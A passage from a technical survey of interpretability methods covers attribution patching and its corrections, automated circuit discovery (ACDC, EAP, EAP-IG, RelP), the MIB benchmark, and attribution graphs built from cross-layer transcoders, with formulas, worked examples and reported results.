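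The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop deals with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9, the estimate rises to 10, which raises the average. The evidence that cancellation was the cause is a little mixed. Of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most clearly, two had direct effects 5.4 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so it needs some other explanation, perhaps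 two indirect effects that cancel.

Kramár and colleagues combined the two fixes in a method called AtP\* and tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Even plain attribution patching beat all four alternatives, which patched components one by one or in groups, and the fixes found more of the components it missed. Plain attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so it does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to differ between prompts. For neurons, they recommend the plain method when averaging this way.

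A researcher can also check for missed components by patching random subsets of those that didn't make the shortlist. For each component, the researcher compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the size of any missed effect. The check assumes that the effects within a subset roughly add up.

Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates ranked candidates. They did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, because they assumed that a researcher would confirm the top candidates with real patches. They also only briefly checked patching in Nanda's direction, from clean into corrupted. AtP\* did notably worse in that direction on the indirect-object task, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

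### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the error. They write $\delta$ for the change in the activation and expand the score to second order:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the patched activation. It accounts for all the computation between that activation and the output. For $M(a) = a^2$, the Hessian is 2, and the formula gives the missing 1 exactly.

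The correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate. Software can compute this term with two backward passes, without writing out the matrix $H$, and the full calculation takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. For a smooth function, their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. Splitting helps even with the flat example, where five steps from 0 to 3 give an estimate of 1.8, close to the true effect of 2.

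The same quantity gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

which compares the correction with the estimate. For $M(a) = a^2$ it is 0.5, and the error is indeed half the estimate. A score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate and could even reverse its sign.

In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged components with a score above 0.3 to find estimates that were off by more than 50%. This caught 89% of those estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score was much more accurate when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

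In four models, the correction reduced the median error for attention heads from between 4% and 7% to about 1% or less. The results vary much more for the heads with large effects, which researchers care more about. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks, the model completes a statement of fact, and the corrupted prompt has a random token in one position.

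| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

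In Pythia-410M the changes were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. The factual tasks had the largest errors to begin with, and most of that error remained after five steps. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, however, it also left an error of 41% on Gemma-2-2B. Either ten steps are far too few for these prompts or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

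The correction also matters less for ranking than for effect sizes. In Zhang and Wang's results for GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, attribution patching still found 19 of the top 20 heads, and with it, all 20. Over all heads, the correction hardly changed the correlation between the estimated and true rankings on any task they reported.

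Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, and that fixes like AtP\* are incomplete because they address only local nonlinearities. The first claim is almost true by definition for an attention head's output, because the output enters the residual stream through a linear map and any nonlinearity must come later. Kramár and colleagues found saturation in queries and keys, which sit just before a softmax, so the two diagnoses are compatible.

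For neurons the claim is less convincing. Zhang and Wang tried correcting each neuron's estimate with $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, where $f$ is the neuron's own activation function and $z$ its input, but the error rose above 750%, worse than with no correction. However, the formula as written omits the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, which the chain rule would multiply by $f''$. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against local curvature as a source of the error. Their other results suggest that the local function matters a lot. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches just before a neuron's activation function and only 4% for patches just after it. Kramár and colleagues had chosen to patch neurons after the function for this reason.

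Their direct comparison with AtP\* is also inconclusive. They used their own implementation of AtP\*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original. The experiments only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters, and most of them change a single token.

### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

Another approach is to run some real patches and use them to correct the gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version Guided-AP. They noticed that the errors for many components have the same sign on a single prompt. Guided-AP therefore patches a small, representative sample of components and adds the median error to the estimate for every component it has not patched. It uses the remaining real patches on the components with the largest estimates.

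Zhang and colleagues tried this on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer of 14,336 neurons. On three tasks, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain is mostly in the accuracy of smaller ones. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error went up in eight of nine settings.

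Guided-AP can also use earlier prompts to correct its estimates. If a head's estimate is too low by a similar amount on most prompts of a task, a researcher can measure the average error on some of them and correct the head's average effect on the rest. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, the kind of task where the curvature correction had helped least. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because of selection bias. Guided-AP had patched the heads with the largest estimates on each earlier prompt, and a head's errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the extra patches used.

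Even perfect estimates would give only the effect of patching one component while the others respond as usual. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, one that still reproduces the model's output when a researcher replaces everything outside it. If two heads can each do the other's job, patching either one alone may have no effect, yet removing both would break the behaviour.

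## How did attribution come to select whole circuits?

Attribution patching scores each component. A circuit also specifies which components feed into which others, and its parts must reproduce the behaviour together. Researchers first automated the search for circuits by intervening on every connection, then replaced most of these interventions with gradients.

Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream, so each has a connection, or edge, to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Patching an edge means giving the later component the corrupted output of the earlier one, while all other components still receive the earlier one's usual output.

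### Testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, patching each component's incoming edges one at a time. After each patch, it runs the model again and measures how far the next-token probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If patching an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves the edge patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the edge. With $\tau = 0.01$, for example, ACDC leaves an edge patched if patching it raises the divergence from 0.050 to 0.053.

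ACDC tests each edge with the edges it has already removed still missing. If two heads can each do the same job, ACDC can remove the first without harm, but then it has to keep the second. The resulting circuit works but leaves out the backup head.

In one test, GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it visited the edges. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did badly when Conmy and colleagues patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when they patched in zeros.

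ACDC is also slow, because it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests.

### Scoring every edge from one backward pass

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with edge attribution patching (EAP). It applies the first-order formula for attribution patching to whatever an edge carries. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

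$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of a loss, such as the negative logit difference, with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt.

Suppose the output of $u$ changes by $(-1, 2)$ between the two prompts. If the gradient at the input of $v$ is $(0.5, 1)$, the edge from $u$ to $v$ scores $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$. If the gradient at another component $w$ is $(2, 1)$, the edge from $u$ to $w$ scores $-2 + 2 = 0$. All edges out of $u$ use the same difference and all edges into $v$ use the same gradient, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

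Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompt pairs, ranked the edges by absolute value and kept the top $k$. They compared the results with circuits found by hand for three tasks: the indirect-object task, the task with years, and a task in which a small model fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. As $k$ grows, a method includes a larger share of the hand-found edges but also a larger share of the others. The area under the curve that plots the first share against the second is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. EAP had a larger area than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had a larger area on the third.

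EAP did this well even though its estimates were rather poor. On the Python task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patches and were typically about twice as large as the real effects. A ranking can still be accurate despite such errors if the important edges stand out. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, a combination that beat EAP alone on the Python task.

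The comparison measures how closely the selected edges match hand-found circuits, which Syed and colleagues concede are imperfect. It does not test whether those edges can do the task.

### Measuring faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested this directly. They ran the model on the clean prompt but patched every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. Let $m$ be the circuit's result on the task metric, $b$ the full model's result on the clean prompt, and $b'$ its result on the corrupted one. Faithfulness is

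$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt. For GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, $b$ is a logit difference of 3.80 and $b'$ is 0.03. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.30 therefore scores $(3.30 - 0.03)/(3.80 - 0.03) \approx 0.87$. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference.

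The same score can mean different things on different tasks. In another of their tasks, the model names the country a given capital belongs to, and the corrupted prompt contains a different capital. Here $b$ is 6.12 and $b'$ is −6.72, so a circuit with a logit difference of zero, which means it favors neither country, already scores $6.72/12.84 \approx 0.52$.

Overlap with a hand-found circuit turned out to be a poor guide to faithfulness. For the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components, and its faithfulness was 0. The equivalent circuit for the task with years scored 0.51. EAP's win over ACDC is therefore weak evidence that EAP finds faithful circuits.

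### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP gives an edge a score of zero if the loss is flat at the clean prompt, even if the loss changes a lot between there and the corrupted prompt. If the loss is the KL divergence, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched clean run and its gradient there is also zero.

Integrated gradients solved this problem for inputs. Attribution patching missed the effect in the earlier example, where $M(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 3. The slope is 0 over only the first third of the path and 1 over the rest, so averaging the gradient gives

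$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) = 2$$

which is the true effect.

Hanna and colleagues built this average into EAP and called the result EAP-IG:

$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG blends these vectors at the input and all the activations in the network change together, so one backward pass per step is enough for all edges. However, the path is no longer specific to any one edge, and the edge scores are not guaranteed to add up to the total change. Hanna and colleagues use $K = 5$, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. Five steps give only a rough average. In the example above, taking the slope at the end of each step gives 2.4 instead of 2.

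Across six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP and EAP-IG differed most on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and on naming the category a thing belongs to. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP block. On the capital-city task, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. But on the indirect-object task, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen with real patches soon passed 0.8.

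Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer than EAP-IG's to the ranking from real patches, and EAP-IG generally agreed better only on the top 50 or so. A cruder method that averages just the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. Most of EAP-IG's benefit therefore seems to come from using gradients from more than one point, with little added by approximating the integral.

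### Relevance propagation in place of the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the single backward pass but changed the rules for it. Relevance patching, or RelP, scores a component as

$$\hat c = (a_{\text{cor}} - a_{\text{cl}}) \cdot \rho$$

where the coefficient $\rho$ comes from relevance propagation and takes the place of the gradient. In practice, the software runs an ordinary backward pass but treats some quantities as constants. In layer normalisation, it holds the scaling factor fixed, which is the remedy described earlier for attribution patching's failure on the residual stream.

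RelP treats a neuron's activation function in a similar way. GPT-2's neurons compute $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and RelP holds $\Phi(z)$ fixed. The coefficient is the neuron's output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and $z$. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, but the output divided by the input is one half. If a patch moves $x$ to zero, multiplying one half by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. For a single neuron, this matches integrated gradients with a zero baseline, without the extra steps. The estimate is exact only if the patch moves the input to zero, and patching in an activation from another prompt usually doesn't do that.

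Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well the scores correlate with the effects of real patches on 100 indirect-object prompts. Each table cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
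| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across eight models, RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The improvement is large for MLP outputs in GPT-2, where attribution patching was already known to fail on the first layer. It is much less impressive in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where no correlation exceeds 0.63. The figures cover one task and compare RelP only with plain attribution patching, not the corrected versions. A high correlation also doesn't show that the top-scoring components form a faithful circuit.

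### Circuits made of latents

Even a faithful circuit can be hard to understand if its parts are heads and neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders instead. For an activation $x$ in the language model, a sparse autoencoder gives

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

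Each latent $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most latents on any given token. The vector $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Marks and colleagues put this sum back into the model in place of $x$. The error term makes the sum equal $x$, so the model's output does not change. Each latent's strength $f_i$ is now part of the computation, so software can compute the gradient of the output with respect to it. A latent's score is its change in strength between two prompts times this gradient. They averaged the gradient over ten steps, because plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They kept the latents whose scores passed a threshold, then scored and filtered the edges between them in a similar way.

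The errors stay in the graph as nodes with their own scores. Without these nodes, a circuit could look complete even though part of the computation ran through something unexplained. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

On verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours the latents, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the circuits' performance, and removing those in the attention and MLP layers did less harm.

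Circuits that are easier to read also tend to be less faithful. Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They could describe an algorithm in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause in between, and others promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance came from outside it.

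An experiment in editing a classifier gives stronger evidence that the latents are useful. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier to predict people's professions, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while how often the predictions matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

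Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later repeated the verb-agreement experiment with RelP. Its circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and it used as much compute as plain attribution patching.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different metrics, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with fixed prompt pairs and a private test set. The tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

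For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under the curve measures how well the circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line at 1 measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, and lower is better. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, the two scores would be 1.5 and 0.5, because the circuits would perform the task better than the full model and so would not match its behavior.

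EAP-IG did best on average on both measures, but its lead in matching the model's behaviour is small. Over the 11 combinations of model and task, the average distance is about 0.07 for EAP-IG, 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.7 for random circuits. EAP-IG's lead over plain EAP here comes entirely from Qwen on the indirect-object task, and plain EAP is slightly ahead over the other ten combinations. EAP-IG's lead is much clearer on task performance, where it scores higher than plain EAP in all 11 cases.

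These scores also depend little on small circuits, which are the only ones a person could read. The area is computed over the share of edges on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges determine only about 5% of the score, while those with 50% to 100% determine half of it.

Mueller and colleagues also tested a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method picks the right edges. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores got 0.44, EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs did best, with 0.81. Actually patching edges one at a time scored only 0.28. They suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of patching single edges may not predict the effect of patching many together. The second problem would also affect any gradient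 method that estimates single-edge effects.

Another part of the benchmark tests methods for finding which units of an activation carry a particular concept. The test replaces the values of those units with their values from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as the concept predicts. Latents from sparse autoencoders were no better than the activation's ordinary dimensions. For the concept of "the answer" in Gemma-2 on the easier science questions, replacing latents gave the predicted result 70% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary dimensions and 88% for directions trained specifically for the concept. These results count against the assumption that latents are always the better units for a circuit.

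In late 2025, three teams entered eight new circuit methods in a competition based on MIB. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that the best task performance came from an ensemble that averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the ensemble scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training data. Its circuits usually matched the model's behaviour about as well as the best existing ones, but on the colour questions in Llama their distance from the model's behaviour was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The ensemble's results cover only the two smallest models, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold in larger ones.

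EAP-IG remained a standard choice in 2026. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the default among the thirteen discovery methods in CircuitKIT, the software library they describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They list RelP among the methods that still need testing across models. The choice between EAP-IG and RelP matters because Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either.

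Some newer methods score components without corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, then look for directions that a task's prompts have in common. They rank components by how much they contribute to these directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, this method did about as well as the EAP methods or better.

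## In what sense are attribution graphs still gradient attribution?

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt, so it needs no corrupted prompt for comparison. Its nodes are mostly latents, and its edges are the effects of one node on another. Each edge weight is gradient times input, computed in a modified copy of the model in which these effects are linear. The weights are therefore exact for the copy, but they describe the original model only if the two work in the same way.

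### Replacing the MLP blocks

MLP blocks make a linear account difficult because they are nonlinear. A gradient between two sparse autoencoder latents several layers apart passes through all the neurons in between, so its slope may hold only near the current activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids these neurons by using transcoders, as a few earlier researchers had done. A transcoder is a network trained to approximate an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a few active latents out of a large dictionary.

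Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's latents, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat y^{\ell}$ over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most latents inactive.

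They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied in detail. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million latents, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million latents, with about 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

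Latents in a cross-layer transcoder write to many layers, which makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced this path to latents in layer 1. However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the shorter graph omitted. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to its mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

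Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's output gives the "replacement model". With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts, those where the original model predicted the right token with at least 80% confidence. Errors also build up in the replacement model, because each layer reads a residual stream that earlier errors have changed.

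### Making the copy match on one prompt

The copy gives a different answer from the original model half the time, so it is a poor guide to how the original reached any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its layer normalisation, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's approximation. The local model holds the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors constant and adds the differences back as fixed error terms.

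With the error terms added, the local model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly. They would match even if the transcoder were useless, because the error terms would supply everything it missed. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

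The graph has nodes for the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is called the virtual weight. For two latents at the same token position, the simplest part of the virtual weight is the dot product of what the source writes and what the target reads. Suppose the source writes along $(1, 0)$ in one layer and $(0, 2)$ in the next, and the target reads along $(0.5, 0.5)$. The two writing vectors add up to $(1, 2)$, so the virtual weight is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. If the source's activation is 2, the edge weight is 3. The full virtual weight also includes every route through attention heads, using the recorded attention patterns.

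The edges into a target add up to its pre-activation $h_t$, the number it computes before applying its threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose the target has two other inputs. One is a latent with an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of $-0.5$, which gives an edge of $-2$. The other is an error term that contributes 0.5. The pre-activation is then $3 - 2 + 0.5 = 1.5$.

The virtual weight is also a derivative. It equals $\partial h_t / \partial a_s$ when the software stops gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the scaling factors, treating them all as constants. This gives

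$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}$$

which is gradient times input, with a latent in place of a pixel and a baseline of zero. To find the edges, Ameisen and colleagues run a backward pass from each target node.

In the local replacement model, gradient times input gives the exact direct effect on a pre-activation, rather than just an estimate. In the example, switching off the first latent while holding the other inputs fixed lowers $h_t$ by 3, from 1.5 to $-1.5$.

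The thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, and they still affect chains of edges. If the target's threshold is 1, the change lowers its activation from 1.5 to zero, a drop of only 1.5 although the edge weight is 3. Any latent further along the chain therefore receives a smaller change than the edge weights imply.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total for the target node, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. In the example, edges of 3, −2 and 0.5 become about 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09. The strength of a path is the product of these shares along it. If $A$ is now the matrix of shares, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

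$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Attribution graphs are pruned by ranking nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keeping those that account for about 80% of it. Edges are pruned in a similar way. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and edges 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one acronym prompt, lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55, and the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounted for fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

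Taking absolute values usefully keeps nodes whose effects cancel in the total, but the influence scores then no longer add up to a change in the output. Exact additivity applies to the edge weights, not to the ranking used to choose which edges a researcher sees.

A person then groups similar latents. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into latents that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these feed into latents that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for all their cases.

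### The same constants in relevance propagation

Relevance propagation for transformers treats some of the same quantities as constants. The closest comparison is in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which applies RelP, a patching method based on relevance propagation, to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper describes RelP as gradient attribution in a locally linear replacement model. It cites a 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues on conservative propagation in transformers and Ameisen and colleagues' circuit tracing as earlier examples of such models.

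| Operation | Relevance rules in Arora and colleagues | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hold the pattern constant | Hold the pattern constant |
| Layer normalisation | Hold the scaling factor constant | Hold the scaling factor constant |
| Neuron's activation function | Hold the ratio of output to input constant | Replace the MLP block with transcoder latents |
| Product of two signals in an MLP block | Halve the gradient | Replace the MLP block with transcoder latents |

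The halving is necessary because gradient times input counts a product twice. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, each factor gets a score of $3 \times 4 = 12$, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient gives each factor 6, so the scores add up to the product, 12.

The two methods therefore treat attention and normalisation identically but differ in how they treat the MLP blocks. Circuit tracing replaces these blocks with a trained approximation, so it needs error terms, while RelP needs none because it changes only the backward pass.

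### Perturbing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by intervening in the original model. They change a latent's activation, often to the negative of its usual value, and calculate how this would change the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They hold those outputs at the changed values and let the later layers run, with the attention patterns still fixed.

In one test, Haiku had to complete "36+59=". The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for a last digit of 9 changed it to 91. Only the last digit changed each time, which supports the two separate paths. The results give less support to any exact account of what happens within them. The 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to 9 in the last digit, but adding 6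 to 6 would have given 92 instead of 91.

Such tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, a direct edge is almost certain to have the predicted effect, because the intervention writes along the same vectors that define the edge. Only predictions about indirect effects can really fail. Ameisen and colleagues also usually perturb whole groups of latents and report the range of layers with the largest effect. They often have to push latents well below zero to change the model's answer.

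They ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts, switching off every latent in each graph. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual change in the second latent. This is good evidence about the relative size of effects, but the comparison ignores their sign.

Another test measures mechanistic faithfulness, meaning how closely the copy and the original respond to the same perturbation. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly worse at matching the direction of the effects and clearly worse at matching their size.

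Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed scaling factors cause much of the error in size. When a perturbation makes the residual stream vector longer, the original model scales it back down, but the local replacement model keeps using the old factor. Fixing the factors helps make the edge weights add up exactly, but it may also make the local replacement model respond wrongly to perturbations. The measurements support links across a few layers reasonably well, but they give much less support to long chains.

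### Attention and other missing parts

An attribution graph holds attention patterns constant, so it can trace what a head moves from one token to another but not why the head attends there. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the second "Aunt" led the model back to it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to that letter in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap makes the graph essentially useless.

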